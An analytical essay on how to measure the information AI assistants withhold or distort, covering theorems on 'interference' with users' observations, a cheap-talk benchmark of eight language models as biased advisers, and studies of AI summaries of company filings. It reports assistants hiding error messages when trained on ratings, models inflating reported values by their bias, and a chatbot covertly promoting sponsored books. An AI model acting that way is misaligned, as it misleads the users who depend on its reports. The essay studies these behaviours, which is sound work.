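The main example concerns CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on its graphics chips. A user asks for a list of the versions they can install. Some of the ten versions are available, and some are compatible with the other software on the machine. The list shows the user which are available, while the assistant sees which are compatible. The assistant can remove any versions from the list before the user sees it. The user then picks one, and earns 1 if it is both available and compatible and 0 otherwise. The assistant can edit the list in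 1,024 ways, all of which interfere with the user's observations except leaving it unchanged. Yet the assistant's best policy is to remove every incompatible version.

The formal version of the example assumes that at least one version is both available and compatible, and that all combinations meeting this condition are equally likely. A user who picks blindly succeeds 26% of the time. With the unedited list, the user picks an available version and succeeds 53% of the time. With the edited list, the user always succeeds, just as they would if the assistant passed on everything it knew. The lost share for this decision is therefore 64% if the assistant leaves the list alone and zero if it hides the incompatible versions.

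A smaller case shows how hiding something can add information. Suppose there are only two versions, both available, and exactly one is compatible.

| Compatible version | List if nothing is hidden | List if version 2 is always hidden | List if the incompatible version is hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 1, 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Version 2 | 1, 2 | 1 | 2 |

Only the last policy reveals which version is compatible. But when version 1 is the compatible one, the last two policies both remove version 2 and produce the same list. Judged on its own, this action can only destroy information, because the user could have crossed version 2 off a full list without help. The user could not have imitated the whole last policy, however, because they would have to know which version to cross off, and a garbling can depend only on the full list, not directly on the state.

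Emmons and colleagues therefore also define interference for policies, where a policy is the assistant's rule for choosing actions from what it has observed. A policy interferes if another policy with the same effects would give a more informative observation to a user who knows which policy the assistant follows. Hiding the incompatible versions is interference at the level of actions but not at the level of policies.

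The edited list is still worse for some administrators. Suppose one is willing to change the other software and only wants to know whether the seventh of the ten versions is available. They guess correctly 51% of the time with no list, 75% with the edited list and 100% with the unedited one, so the editing removes half of the list's value to them. The two lists are therefore unranked in the Blackwell order, like the cautious and lenient assistants. If the seventh version is missing from the edited list, there is still a one in three chance that it is available, but an administrator who believed the list was complete would put that chance at zero.

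### One reply or a whole policy

Three theorems give conditions under which a perfectly aligned assistant can avoid interference. Each concerns an optimal policy pair, meaning a user policy and an assistant policy that together achieve the highest possible expected payoff.

Theorem 4.2 shows that some optimal pair involves no interfering actions if the assistant has no private information, meaning that the user's observations are enough to work out everything the assistant observes. The proof starts with any optimal pair and replaces each interfering action with its more informative equivalent. The user knows when these replacements happen, so they can garble the richer observation privately and act as before, which leaves the payoff unchanged. If the garbling is random, the user has to behave consistently with earlier random draws, and a separate lemma shows that they can do this without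 storing the draws. This is the argument for why garbling never helps an ideal user, extended to a game with many steps.

In one example from Emmons and colleagues, an assistant tries to install software on a machine where logging is off. The installation fails half the time. The user can then run an experiment, which gets them 1 if the software works and −2 if it doesn't. Without a log, running the experiment would lose 0.5 on average, so the user doesn't run it and gets 0. If the assistant turns logging on first, the user runs the experiment only after a successful installation and gets 0.5 on average. The optimal assistant therefore reveals its failures. Emmons and colleagues contrast this with training on human ratings, which can reward an assistant for hiding error messages.

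In Theorem 4.5, the assistant may have private information but also has a free, unlimited channel to the user. Some optimal pair still has no interfering actions. The assistant reports everything it observes, so the user can work out what the assistant would have done, and the previous proof applies. In the CUDA example, the assistant could leave the list unchanged and add a note about which versions are compatible. Emmons and colleagues expect interference to matter even for assistants that can send text, because real messages take time to read and users may not understand them.

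Theorem 4.7 holds without either condition: in every game, some optimal pair involves no interference at the level of policies. The replacement argument might never end here, because there are infinitely many policies and each might have a more informative one. The proof avoids this by choosing, at each step, an optimal policy that leaves the user with the least average uncertainty about the state, measured by entropy. Such a policy exists because average entropy changes continuously with the policy and the set of optimal policies is closed and bounded. Any strictly more informative policy with the same effects would also be optimal, since the user could garble its messages, but it would leave less uncertainty, which contradicts the choice.

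These results favour measuring the assistant's whole policy over scoring a single reply. A reviewer who counts every omission in one conversation as a loss would give the same score to an assistant that hides incompatible versions and one that happens to hide the same versions at random. To tell them apart, the reviewer needs to know what each assistant would have shown if other versions had been compatible. The lost share accounts for this because it depends on the probability of every message in every state, so estimating it requires many replies in different states.

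Policy-level measurement also has a weakness, since it counts information as disclosed if an ideally informed user could decode it. Emmons and colleagues describe an assistant that replaces a crude temperature reading with its own estimate. Each replacement is interference at the level of the action, but the policy as a whole can be highly informative. The same would be true if the assistant added 7 to every estimate, provided the user knew to subtract it. The measured loss could therefore be zero even if real users were misled every time.

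Theorem 4.7 can also depend on implausible behaviour by the user. In another example, a user chooses between two computers for a job, and the assistant later chooses one for them for a second job. The user cares a lot about whether a computer uses graphics chips or ordinary processors, and a little about the brand of processor. Sometimes both computers on offer have ordinary processors. The assistant can make one of them look like a graphics machine to learn the user's preference from their choice. If each preference is equally likely, the user loses 0.5 on average on the first job, because they can no longer pick their favourite brand, but gains 5 on average on the second. The right type of computer is worth 10 on that job, and the assistant would otherwise have to guess which type the user prefers.

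The user could instead signal their preference by a code, choosing the first of two ordinary machines if they like graphics chips and the second if they don't. This code makes an optimal pair without interference possible, but few people would think of it. If the user chooses the computer they like best, the assistant's best response interferes at both levels. The problem disappears if the user can tell the assistant what they want. If they can't, a lost share calculated for the first job alone would leave out what the user gains on the second.

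### A summary that beats the manual

All three theorems assume that the user makes the best possible decisions. Emmons and colleagues also study a user who chooses at random, with better options more likely. The probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(β × expected payoff), a rule known as Boltzmann rationality. At β = 0 all options are equally likely, and when β is large the user almost always picks the best one.

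Suppose this user is about to run a command with one of two flags (settings that change what a command does). One flag is worth 0 and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with all four possibilities equally likely. The full manual says which flag is better and by how much. A short summary says only which is better, so the better flag has an expected payoff of 4. The summary is a garbling of the manual, and an ideal user earns 4 on average with either. For a user with β = 1, the averages are:

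Manual: ½ × 7 × e⁷/(e⁷ + 1) + ½ × 1 × e/(e + 1) ≈ 3.86

Summary: 4 × e⁴/(e⁴ + 1) ≈ 3.93

The summary helps because this user is careless when little is at stake. After reading in the manual that the difference is only 1, they choose the wrong flag 27% of the time. The summary omits the size of the difference, so their error rate is 1.8% in every case. When the difference is 7, that is worse than the 0.1% error rate with the manual, but the gain at low stakes outweighs this loss. Without any information, the user would earn 2. The summary adds 1.93 to that and the manual adds 1.86, so the summary's lost share is about −4%.

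The result comes entirely from the assumption that the user's errors depend on the perceived stakes. Emmons and colleagues describe the manual as more complicated and easier to misread, but their calculation doesn't include length or complexity. The same assumption is why the usual argument for more information fails. An ideal user could read the manual and then act as if they had seen only the summary, but the user in this example cannot ignore the stakes once they know them.

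The summary's advantage is small, at most 0.09 at any β, and the manual is better when β is below about 0.77. Emmons and colleagues prove that a version of this pattern holds generally. For a user who chooses almost at random, extra information never reduces the expected payoff, because it makes the options differ more on average, so even a weak tendency to choose better options earns more. For a very accurate user, extra information that never changes which option is best slightly reduces the payoff, because it sometimes makes the options look closer together. (The paper states this second result with the inequality reversed, but its proof and the example with the flags both support the version given here.) If the information can change which option is best, a sufficiently accurate user is better off having it.

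### Choosing among five products

Emmons and colleagues simulated the same kind of user choosing among five products. Each product has two qualities, drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and its payoff is their sum. The user sees only the first quality, and the assistant sees the second quality of anywhere from none to all five products. The assistant can communicate only by hiding a fixed number of products. Its best choice is to hide those with the lowest second quality, counting any it hasn't seen as 0.5. They ran 30,000 trials for each setting, varying the user's accuracy β from 0.01 to 100 and the number of products the assistant knew about.

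When the user chose almost at random and the assistant knew about two products, it was best for the assistant to hide four of the five, which made the choice for the user. Hiding products did more harm as the user became more accurate, because it removed options whose first quality the user could judge. If the assistant knew nothing, every hidden product lowered the average payoff. Hiding products became more useful as the assistant knew more, but only up to a certain level of knowledge.

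Exact averages for the extreme cases show how large these effects are. An accurate user who sees m products picks the one with the highest first quality, which averages m/(m + 1). That product's second quality is, on average, the mean for the visible products. This mean rises as the assistant hides the products with the lowest second quality, and it equals (11 − m)/12 if the assistant knows about all five products.

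| Products hidden | Random user, assistant knows 2 | Accurate user, assistant knows 0 | Accurate user, assistant knows 2 | Accurate user, assistant knows 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.30 | 1.35 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 1.08 | 1.25 | 1.33 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 1.13 | 1.17 | 1.29 | 1.42 |
| 4 | 1.21 | 1.00 | 1.21 | 1.33 |

For an accurate user, an assistant that knows about two products should hide only one, for a gain of just 0.02. An assistant that knows about all five should hide two or three, which raises the average from 1.33 to 1.42. If it could instead tell the user the second quality of every product, the average would be 1.48. Hiding a fixed number of products is therefore better than saying nothing, but when the user can make use of both qualities, it loses at least 42% of what the assistant's knowledge could add.

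These users are simulated. The closest evidence from real people comes from a study that restricted their choices without hiding anything. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, had 1,600 people play a game about containing wildfires. At each step, an AI system limited which burning tiles the player could put out. With the best amount of narrowing, players did about 30% better than people playing alone and about 2% better than the AI system alone. As in the simulation, the best setting lay between leaving all options open and allowing only the AI system's first choice. Because players could still see every fire, their improvement is evidence for limiting the options of error-prone users, but it doesn't show that withholding information helps them.

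### When full disclosure stops being the ideal

Even a user who makes no mistakes may not read everything. In *Optimal Attention Management*, Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei (2020) study an adviser who wants the user to decide well but ignores the effort the user spends absorbing information. With only two states, full disclosure is always best for this adviser. With three or more, the user can choose which distinctions to learn, and the adviser may want to withhold some information to influence that choice.

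In their example, a teacher prepares a student for an exam where each answer is false (−1), uncertain (0) or true (1). The student answers with a number between −1 and 1 and is penalised by the squared error. The effort of learning is κ times the squared distance between the student's probabilities before and after. Suppose the three answers are equally likely and κ = 0.6. If the teacher explains everything, the student learns only whether a question leans towards true or false, because separating out the uncertain ones isn't worth the effort. The student then answers −2/3 or 2/3, and the average squared error is 0.22. If the teacher instead presents about 7% of the true and false questions as uncertain, the categories become slightly less sharp and so easier to learn, just enough to make learning all three worthwhile. The average error falls to about 0.04. With no teaching it would be 0.67,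 so the student loses a third of the available value under full disclosure and only 7% when the teacher withholds some information.

The student is nevertheless worse off once their effort counts. Net of learning costs, full disclosure is worth 0.31 to them and the edited lesson 0.27. This has to be so for any user who chooses what to absorb, because with full disclosure they could have learned just what the edited lesson contains. An assistant that withholds facts to focus its user's attention may therefore improve their decisions while taking more of their time than they would have chosen to spend. Whether full disclosure is still the ideal depends on whether the payoff includes that time. (A limit on the length of a summary is a different matter, since it restricts what the assistant can send and not what the user chooses to absorb.)

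Misinterpreting evidence can harm users even if reading it takes no effort. *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (Whitmeyer, 2023) considers someone choosing between doing nothing, which yields 0, and an action that yields 20 in a good state and −30 in a bad one. Both states are initially equally likely, and acting is worthwhile when the good state is more than 60% likely. Suppose the user under-reacts and moves only halfway from the prior to the correct posterior.

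| Correct posterior | Probability of this posterior | User's belief | Acts? | Expected payoff if the user acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse report: 0 | 1/3 | 1/4 | No | −30 |
| Coarse report: 3/4 | 2/3 | 5/8 | Yes | 7.5 |
| Detailed report: 0 | 1/3 | 1/4 | No | −30 |
| Detailed report: 5/8 | 1/3 | 9/16 | No | 1.25 |
| Detailed report: 7/8 | 1/3 | 11/16 | Yes | 13.75 |

This user earns 5 on average with the coarse report but only 4.58 with the detailed one, although an ideal user would earn 5 with either. The detailed report splits the good news into strong and weak, and the user fails to act on the weak news.

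Over-reacting to a report is more dangerous than under-reacting. Suppose a report either proves the bad state or raises the probability of the good one to 9/16, which isn't enough to justify acting. A user who over-reacts and believes the probability is 5/8 acts anyway and loses 1.67 on average, but would have lost nothing by ignoring the report. Whitmeyer notes that an under-reacting user is never worse off with a report than without one, whereas an over-reacting user's losses have no upper limit.

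Whitmeyer proves that these are not isolated cases. Among users whose belief after a message depends only on what the correct posterior would be, only those who follow Bayes' rule both never lose from more information and benefit from each strict improvement in some decision. Yang and Yang (2026) prove a related result in *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling*. For a broad class of updating rules, ranking sources by garbling matches some ranking by value only if the rule is Bayes' rule or a version of it in which the user transforms their prior, updates it correctly and transforms the result back.

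Most real users probably depart from Bayes' rule in some way, so it helps to report two figures. The first is the lost share for an ideal user, which measures how much information the assistant's messages destroyed. The second is the difference between what actual users earn with those messages and what they earn after full disclosure, which measures how much the messages helped or hurt them. In the coarse-report example, the first figure is zero, and the user earns 0.42 more with the coarse report than after full disclosure. Reporting only one figure would leave out either the missing detail or the fact that this user was better off without it.

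In *Irreversible Failure Reverses the Value of Information*, Kirk (2026) makes the broader claim that more precise information raises the risk of collapse when failure is permanent and beliefs can trigger it. Suppose depositors run on a bank whenever they think it is less than 50% likely to be sound, and a run always destroys it. If they start out 60% confident, silence saves the bank, while full disclosure causes a run 40% of the time. But if they start out 40% confident, silence guarantees a run, and full disclosure saves the bank 40% of the time. Kirk treats the chance of survival as concave around the threshold, which would make information harmful on both sides of it, but a sudden drop is not concave.

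The worked example in the paper also has a sign error. Kirk calculates that, when the underlying state is good, the probability of collapse approaches 1 as the signals become perfectly precise. With the sign corrected, it approaches 0. Kirk also measures survival rather than how well people decide. A depositor would want to know that a bank was unsound even if acting on that knowledge helped bring it down.

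Information cannot hurt someone who decides alone and uses it well, even when the consequences are permanent. If the used car cannot be returned, the buyer loses more on a faulty one, but the inspection report still does no harm. Bank runs differ because one depositor's information affects what others do. Emmons and colleagues cite earlier work showing that, in games with conflicting interests, making a fact known to everyone can leave all the players worse off. An assistant that advises many people in the same market could face this problem, and a lost share calculated separately for each user would not reflect it.

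## A test of language models as advisers paid to exaggerate

The assistants discussed so far share their users' goals, but many advisers do not. An estate agent selling a house, for example, wants the buyer to overvalue it slightly. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford, 1982) works out how much such an adviser can communicate to a user who knows about the conflict. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Amiri-Margavi and colleagues, 2026) puts eight language models in the adviser's position and compares their messages with the theory.

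### Why a biased adviser stays vague

In the version of the model used for the test, the state ω is a number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The adviser sees the state and sends a message, which costs nothing and which the user cannot check. Economists call this cheap talk. The user then chooses a number a between 0 and 1, and the payoffs are:

User: −(a − ω)²

Adviser: −(a − ω − b)²

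The user wants to match the state, while the adviser wants the user to overshoot it by b. Both of them know b.

The user cannot rely on an adviser with these payoffs to state the exact number. If the user believed every statement, the adviser would add b to the true number. A user who expected that would subtract b, so the adviser would add 2b, and so on. In an equilibrium, neither side could gain by changing its behaviour alone. Crawford and Sobel proved that in every equilibrium the adviser reveals, in effect, only which of several intervals contains the state. The adviser is not tempted to exaggerate slightly, because the smallest exaggeration is to name the next interval, which would usually move the user further than the adviser wants.

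The lengths of the intervals follow from one condition. A user who learns that the state is in some interval chooses its midpoint. If the state is exactly on a boundary t, the adviser must be indifferent between the messages for the two intervals that meet there, so the adviser's ideal action, t + b, must be halfway between their midpoints. If the lower interval has length ℓⱼ and the upper one ℓⱼ₊₁, the midpoints are t − ℓⱼ/2 and t + ℓⱼ₊₁/2, and their average is t + (ℓⱼ₊₁ − ℓⱼ)/4. Setting this equal to t + b gives

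ℓⱼ₊₁ = ℓⱼ + 4b

Each interval is therefore longer than the one below it by 4b. Since N intervals must add up to 1, the first has length 1/N − 2b(N − 1). This has to be positive, which limits the number of intervals:

N(N − 1) < 1/(2b)

For b = 0.12, the right-hand side is about 4.17, so two intervals are possible (2 × 1 = 2) but three are not (3 × 2 = 6). The first interval has length 0.5 − 0.24 = 0.26, so the adviser's two messages mean "between 0 and 0.26" and "between 0.26 and 1". The user responds with 0.13 or 0.63. An adviser who sees a state of 0.26 would like the user to choose 0.38, which is halfway between those two responses. Once b reaches 0.25, even two intervals are impossible and the adviser can convey nothing.

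The game also has equilibria with fewer intervals, including one in which the user ignores the adviser. Sobel and Crawford show that, under some further assumptions, the equilibrium with the most intervals is best for both sides on average. Hasani Balyani and colleagues use that equilibrium as their standard of comparison.

### The same advice in bits and in payoffs

A user without advice chooses 0.5 and has an average squared error of 1/12. Full disclosure reduces the error to zero, so it is worth 1/12. The state falls in an interval of length ℓ with probability ℓ, and the average squared error is then ℓ²/12. Adding up the intervals and dividing by 1/12 gives a simple formula for the lost share:

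lost share = Σⱼ ℓⱼ³

For b = 0.12 this is 0.26³ + 0.74³, or 42%.

Mutual information gives a much gloomier figure. Hasani Balyani and colleagues divide the scale into 20 equal bins and report mutual information as a fraction of the 4.32 bits needed to identify the right bin. The two-interval message supplies 0.79 bits, so its normalised mutual information is 0.183, which suggests that 82% of the information is lost. The two measures disagree at every level of bias in the test:

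| Bias b | Intervals in equilibrium | Share of bits lost | Lost share for squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 47% | 4% |
| 0.04 | 4 | 67% | 16% |
| 0.08 | 3 | 78% | 32% |
| 0.12 | 2 | 82% | 42% |

Measuring information in bits counts fine distinctions as much as broad ones, whereas someone whose loss is the squared error cares mostly about avoiding big mistakes. Telling that person only which half of the scale contains the state conveys 1 of the 4.32 bits, or 23%, but removes 75% of the average squared error.

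The share of bits lost also depends on how finely the researcher divides the scale. With 10 bins, the two-interval message would score 0.22 instead of 0.183, and with 100 bins it would score 0.12. As the bins get narrower, the score approaches zero, because identifying a bin takes more bits while the message stays the same. The share lost in terms of squared error does not depend on the bins.

The 42% is still specific to squared error. Suppose the user instead decides whether to make an investment that pays ω − c. If c is 0.26, the adviser's two messages perfectly separate good investments from bad ones, and the lost share is zero. The expected state is only 0.63 even after the more favourable message, so if c is 0.63 or more, the user never has a reason to invest and the lost share is 100%.

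### Eight models as advisers

Hasani Balyani and colleagues first tested four models without extended reasoning: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama-3.3-70B. They later added four reasoning models: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K3. Each model received the same 200 randomly drawn states at a bias of 0 and at each of the four bias levels in the table.

The test used three prompts for every combination. Each prompt contained the state, the adviser's payoff rule and a request for one short message. The first added nothing else, the second added an instruction to maximise the model's own payoff, and the third added a statement that accurate and honest communication was important. These runs produced about 24,000 of the 39,569 messages. The rest came from a repeat with Claude Sonnet 5 set to reason for longer, and from two runs with a hint about the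 intervals in the prompt.

A decoder, meaning a fitted procedure that turns a message into an estimate of the state, took the place of a human user who would read the messages and act on them. For each model, bias and prompt, Hasani Balyani and colleagues fitted the decoder to four fifths of the messages, then used it to estimate the state for the remaining fifth. If a message contained a number, the decoder used a regression on that number. Otherwise it used a sentence embedding, a list of numbers that a separate model computes to represent a text's meaning. From the estimates, the researchers calculated squared errors and normalised mutual information. They also counted the steps in the estimates as the state rose, since an adviser who uses intervals should produce estimates that rise in steps.

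Without a hint, the models stated the true value plus their bias instead of using the intervals, so when b was 0.12 they reported a state of 0.50 as 0.62. Normalised mutual information stayed between 0.82 and 0.96, compared with 0.18 to 0.53 in the equilibrium. In the original run with four models, prompting for honesty rather than for the highest payoff made almost no difference. People in laboratory versions of the game also tend to reveal more than the theory predicts, though the experiments that Hasani Balyani and colleagues cite don't show people disclosing nearly everything.

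Tiny errors can lower the score to 0.82, so that score doesn't necessarily mean the models withheld nearly a fifth of their information. Suppose a decoder's estimates are always 0.01 too high. One state in five then lands in the next bin, and normalised mutual information falls to about 0.84. The average squared error is only 0.0001, or about 0.1% of the value of full disclosure.

### Users who subtract the bias and users who don't

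A user who knows that the adviser always adds 0.12 can subtract it and recover the exact state. The exaggerated number and the true one are therefore garblings of each other, so the exaggeration destroys no information for an ideal user.

*Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) distinguishes lying, deception and damage. A lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false, given the accepted meaning of the words. Deception leaves the listener with beliefs further from the truth than another available message would have, and damage leads the listener to a worse decision. An adviser who says 0.62 when the state is 0.50 is lying by this definition, but does not deceive or damage a user who subtracts 0.12. Sobel also shows that relabeling the messages in a cheap-talk game preserves an equilibrium if the user's interpretation changes to match.

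A user who takes the number literally will choose an action that is too high by b, or will choose 1 if the number is above 1. The lost share for squared error is then 12b² − 8b³:

| Bias b | Exaggerated number, user subtracts b | Exaggerated number, user believes it | Equilibrium intervals, ideal user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0% | 0.1% | 4% |
| 0.04 | 0% | 2% | 16% |
| 0.08 | 0% | 7% | 32% |
| 0.12 | 0% | 16% | 42% |

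Even a gullible user does better here with an exaggerating model than an ideal user does with an adviser who sticks to the intervals. Exaggeration can do more harm in other decisions, such as an investment that is worthwhile only if the state is above 0.9. A literal-minded user buys whenever the adviser's number is above 0.9, which happens whenever the state is above 0.78. The bad purchases lose 0.0072 on average, more than the 0.005 that full disclosure is worth, so the advice leaves this user worse off than no advice at all.

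The exaggeration is harmless to an ideal user only if its size is constant and the user knows that size. If the adviser is equally likely to add 0 or 0.12 and the user cannot tell which, the best response to most messages is to subtract 0.06, and the lost share is about 4% even for an ideal user.

*Credulity, lies, and costly talk* (Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, 2007) shows that inflated statements can persist in equilibrium if the adviser loses something by lying or if some users believe what they hear. Sophisticated users infer the true state, while credulous ones act on the inflated figure. The result requires a scale with no upper limit. On a scale that stops at 1, an adviser who adds 0.12 would exceed the limit whenever the state is above 0.88. If the adviser instead reported 1 for all those states, the loss under squared error would be only 0.12³, or 0.2%, of the value.

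Stock traders are a real example of the two kinds of user. Analysts' recommendations are too favourable on average, and *Are Investors Naive About Incentives?* (Malmendier and Shanthikumar, 2007) found that large traders corrected for this. They did not react unusually to "buy" recommendations, and they sold on "hold". Small traders bought on "buy" and did nothing on "hold", and their portfolios earned abnormally low returns.

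Telling people about a bias doesn't reliably teach them to correct for it. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) describes an experiment in which people guessed the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had better information. Some advisers earned more when the guess was too high. When the guessers were told this, the advisers exaggerated more and the guessers didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it, so they earned less than guessers who had been told nothing. A second experiment with house prices had the same result. Participants knew the direction of the bias but not its size, so they had to guess how much to subtract, whereas the subtraction is trivial in the theoretical model.

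Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 people to choose an e-book from a catalogue where a random fifth of the titles were sponsored. When a chatbot had instructions to promote the sponsored titles, 61.2% of people chose one. With an advance warning and labels on the sponsored titles, 55.5% did, a difference that was not statistically significant. Correcting for a slanted sales pitch is harder than correcting a number, because the reader has no fixed amount to subtract. In the theoretical model in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), users who expect the right amount of flattery discount it correctly on average, but naive users do not.

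The benchmark's decoder behaves like the most sophisticated of these users. It is given many messages paired with the true states, learns the size of the offset and removes it. The high scores therefore show that the messages contained the information, but they are weak evidence of how well someone reading a single message would do.

### The decoder that could not read intervals

In another part of the study, Hasani Balyani and colleagues ran all eight models again at the four positive levels of bias, this time telling them how many intervals the equilibrium has. Some of the reasoning models then began to answer with intervals, and the same decoder misread these answers because it had been designed for messages containing a single number.

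For GPT-5.5 at b = 0.01, for example, the original decoder gave a normalised mutual information of 0.170. This was less than a third of the equilibrium value of 0.529, so the model appeared to conceal far more than a strategic adviser would. The same messages scored 0.540 with a new decoder that could read intervals, which means the original decoder had missed about two thirds of the information in them.

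For example, suppose an adviser with b = 0.12 writes either "below 0.26" or "above 0.26". These mean different things, but a decoder that extracts only the number gets 0.26 from both, so the messages appear to carry no information.

Hasani Balyani and colleagues had planned a safeguard that required the decoder to explain at least 90% of the variation in the state when the bias was zero. But models with no bias and no hint stated the number outright, so passing this check showed only that the decoder could read numbers. The runs with hints did not include a bias of zero, so the check could not be applied to them. A second check, which had no fitted component, exposed the error by counting the messages that stated the equilibrium interval containing the true state. With the correct hint, Gemini 3.5 Flash did this in 84% to 99% of its messages, depending on the bias, and GPT-5.5 in 65% to 80%.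 Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3 did it in 20% to 64%, and the four models without extended reasoning never did.

Two other errors were of the same kind. An early version of the study used a decoder based only on sentence embeddings, which barely reflect the value of a number in a text, so the decoder scored nearly full disclosure as near silence.

The other error was in counting steps. The procedure chose the number of steps K that minimised the squared error of the fit plus a penalty of 5.3 per step. With 200 states spread evenly between 0 and 1, the total squared variation is only about 17. For an adviser who reveals everything, the sum is therefore about 22.0 with one step, 14.8 with two and 17.7 with three, so the procedure chose two. It also chose two for the seven-interval equilibrium. Hasani Balyani and colleagues fixed the procedure by scaling the squared error to an independent estimate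 of the noise, then checked that the new version could recover the right number of steps from artificial advisers whose behaviour they knew.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, provide a general way to think about these failures. They define information relative to a family V of prediction rules that the reader is able to use:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

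Here H_V(Y) is the lowest average logarithmic loss that any rule in V can achieve when predicting Y without the message X, and H_V(Y | X) is the lowest with it. If V contains every possible rule, their difference is ordinary mutual information. If V is limited, processing a message can increase the usable information in it. For example, decrypting an intercepted message doesn't increase its mutual information with the enemy's plans, but it greatly increases the information usable by someone who could not break the code.

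A fitted decoder measures usable information of this kind. Apart from sampling error, a poor decoder can only understate what a message contains, because its estimates are a garbling of the message. A lost share calculated from those estimates is therefore an upper limit on what the adviser destroyed. If a better decoder lowers the figure, the first decoder, not the adviser, lost the difference. The corrected score for GPT-5.5 is likewise only the best that the second decoder could achieve.

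Hasani Balyani and colleagues conclude that any benchmark whose main result depends on a learned decoder also needs a measurement that doesn't. Such a measurement is practical when the theory specifies exactly what a message should contain. Most advice comes with no list of correct intervals, so a researcher would have to check the decoder by other means, such as by having people read a sample of the messages or writing test messages whose content is known. The tests should cover every format that appears in the data, since a decoder can pass every test on one format and fail on another.

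### An adviser with nothing to gain from vagueness

The hint seldom helped the models that followed it. Knowing the number of intervals raised the adviser's own loss in 29 of 32 combinations of model and bias. This is because the simulated user's decoder adjusts to whatever the adviser does and removes any constant exaggeration. An adviser who reveals everything therefore has a loss of b², while one who uses intervals has a loss of b² plus the user's average squared error. For b = 0.12, the losses are 0.0144 and 0.0496. Full disclosure was thus the best policy for the adviser as well as the most informative one, and Hasani Balyani and colleagues accept that their results do not show what the models would do if being vague reduced the adviser's loss.

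The constant exaggeration gained the models nothing against this user either. It would have worked on a user who believed every number, because such a user would choose exactly the action the adviser wants, at least until the number passed 1. The models might have assumed they were advising such a user, or they might have compromised between reporting the state and reporting what they wanted. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the reasoning models' behaviour, since they correctly identified both sides' ideal actions in 41 of 45 test questions. The other four models did so in 39 of 60, and Llama-3.3-70B got only 7% right.

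It is also unclear whether the models that produced the correct intervals had calculated them, because the formula is standard and probably appears in their training data. Hasani Balyani and colleagues ran the game again with a hint that overstated the number of intervals by two, giving a number that is impossible at every bias tested. Gemini 3.5 Flash ignored the hint and stated a correct interval in 9% to 35% of its messages, while no other model did so in more than 2%. GPT-5.5 often followed the hint by sending only a label such as "Interval 9", which would mean nothing to a user who had not been told where that interval began.

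The game's simplest limitation, and perhaps the most important for real advice, is that an adviser can't leave out part of the truth. The state is a single number, with every value equally likely, so the adviser can only exaggerate it or report it vaguely. An estate agent can describe the kitchen accurately and never mention the damp, and a buyer who knows the agent is biased still has no figure to adjust for that bias.

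## Summaries of company filings that change the decision

An adviser who leaves things out is harder to study than one who exaggerates a number, because the researcher has to know what the adviser could have said. When the adviser summarizes a public document, the researcher can give the same reader the summary and the full text separately and compare the resulting decisions. Lee and colleagues did this with disclosures from the S&P 100, a group of large American companies. An ordinary AI summary changed the reader's view of the company in 25% to 32% of cases.

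### Replaying the decision

The study used 300 sections of quarterly filings in which managers discuss their company's results, and 297 transcripts of earnings calls, in which executives talk to investors. All the texts came from the first three quarters of fiscal 2025. A language model reduced each one to exactly 20 bullet points, about 4% of its original length.

The readers were also language models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5. After reading each text, they gave probabilities for three outcomes in the next quarter: "bear" (the shares return less than −5%), "bull" (more than 5%) and "neutral" (anything in between). Lee and colleagues told them to ignore share prices and anything else they knew about the company. They then averaged the probabilities from three readings of each text and took the most probable outcome as the reader's decision. The flip rate is the share of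 documents for which the summary and the full text lead to different decisions.

The second measure is the distance between the reader's beliefs after the summary, p_c, and after the full source, p_s:

belief distance = ½ Σᵥ |p_c(v) − p_s(v)|

where v runs over the three outcomes. This is the total variation distance that Le Cam's deficiency also uses, applied to beliefs about one document.

The two measures can give different results. Suppose the full text leads a reader to probabilities of 30% bear, 34% neutral and 36% bull, and the summary swaps the last two. The decision changes from "bull" to "neutral", but the belief distance is only 0.02. If the summary instead moves a reader from 5%, 15% and 80% to 25%, 30% and 45%, the decision stays "bull" but the distance is 0.35.

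A language model can also make a different decision when it reads the same text twice. Lee and colleagues therefore had the readers reread the full texts, which gave a noise floor for both measures. The table shows this floor and the results for several ways of shortening the texts, averaged over the two readers.

| Method | Flips, filings | Distance, filings | Flips, calls | Distance, calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
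| Rereading the full text | 7.0% | 0.050 | 5.7% | 0.041 |
| Ordinary summary | 31.5% | 0.153 | 24.9% | 0.128 |
| Two models' summaries merged | 25.6% | 0.121 | 21.7% | 0.114 |
| Summary with instructions to keep context | 21.2% | 0.096 | 22.1% | 0.111 |
| Better of two such summaries, after checks against the source | 19.5% | 0.096 | 19.9% | 0.106 |
| Deleting low-information words (LLMLingua) | 49.8% | 0.218 | 59.7% | 0.276 |

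The ordinary summaries in the table came from GPT-5.4-mini. Lee and colleagues tested four summarising models, and each had a flip rate more than twice the floor. Any two models led to the same decision only about 75% of the time. Some made the reader's view of a company more favourable where others made it less favourable, so an investor's decision can depend on which model wrote the summary. A reader who knew which way a model usually shifts that view could correct for it, but the shifts also varied from company to company.

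### Missing caveats

Lee and colleagues split each filing into individual facts and sorted them into headlines, context and boilerplate. A headline fact carries the main signal, such as a rise in sales. A context fact affects how to read that signal. For example, the rise may have come from a one-off order. Context made up 25% of the facts in the filings but only 9% of those in the summaries. Earnings calls are shorter, so more of their facts fit into 20 bullets, and their summaries kept most of the context.

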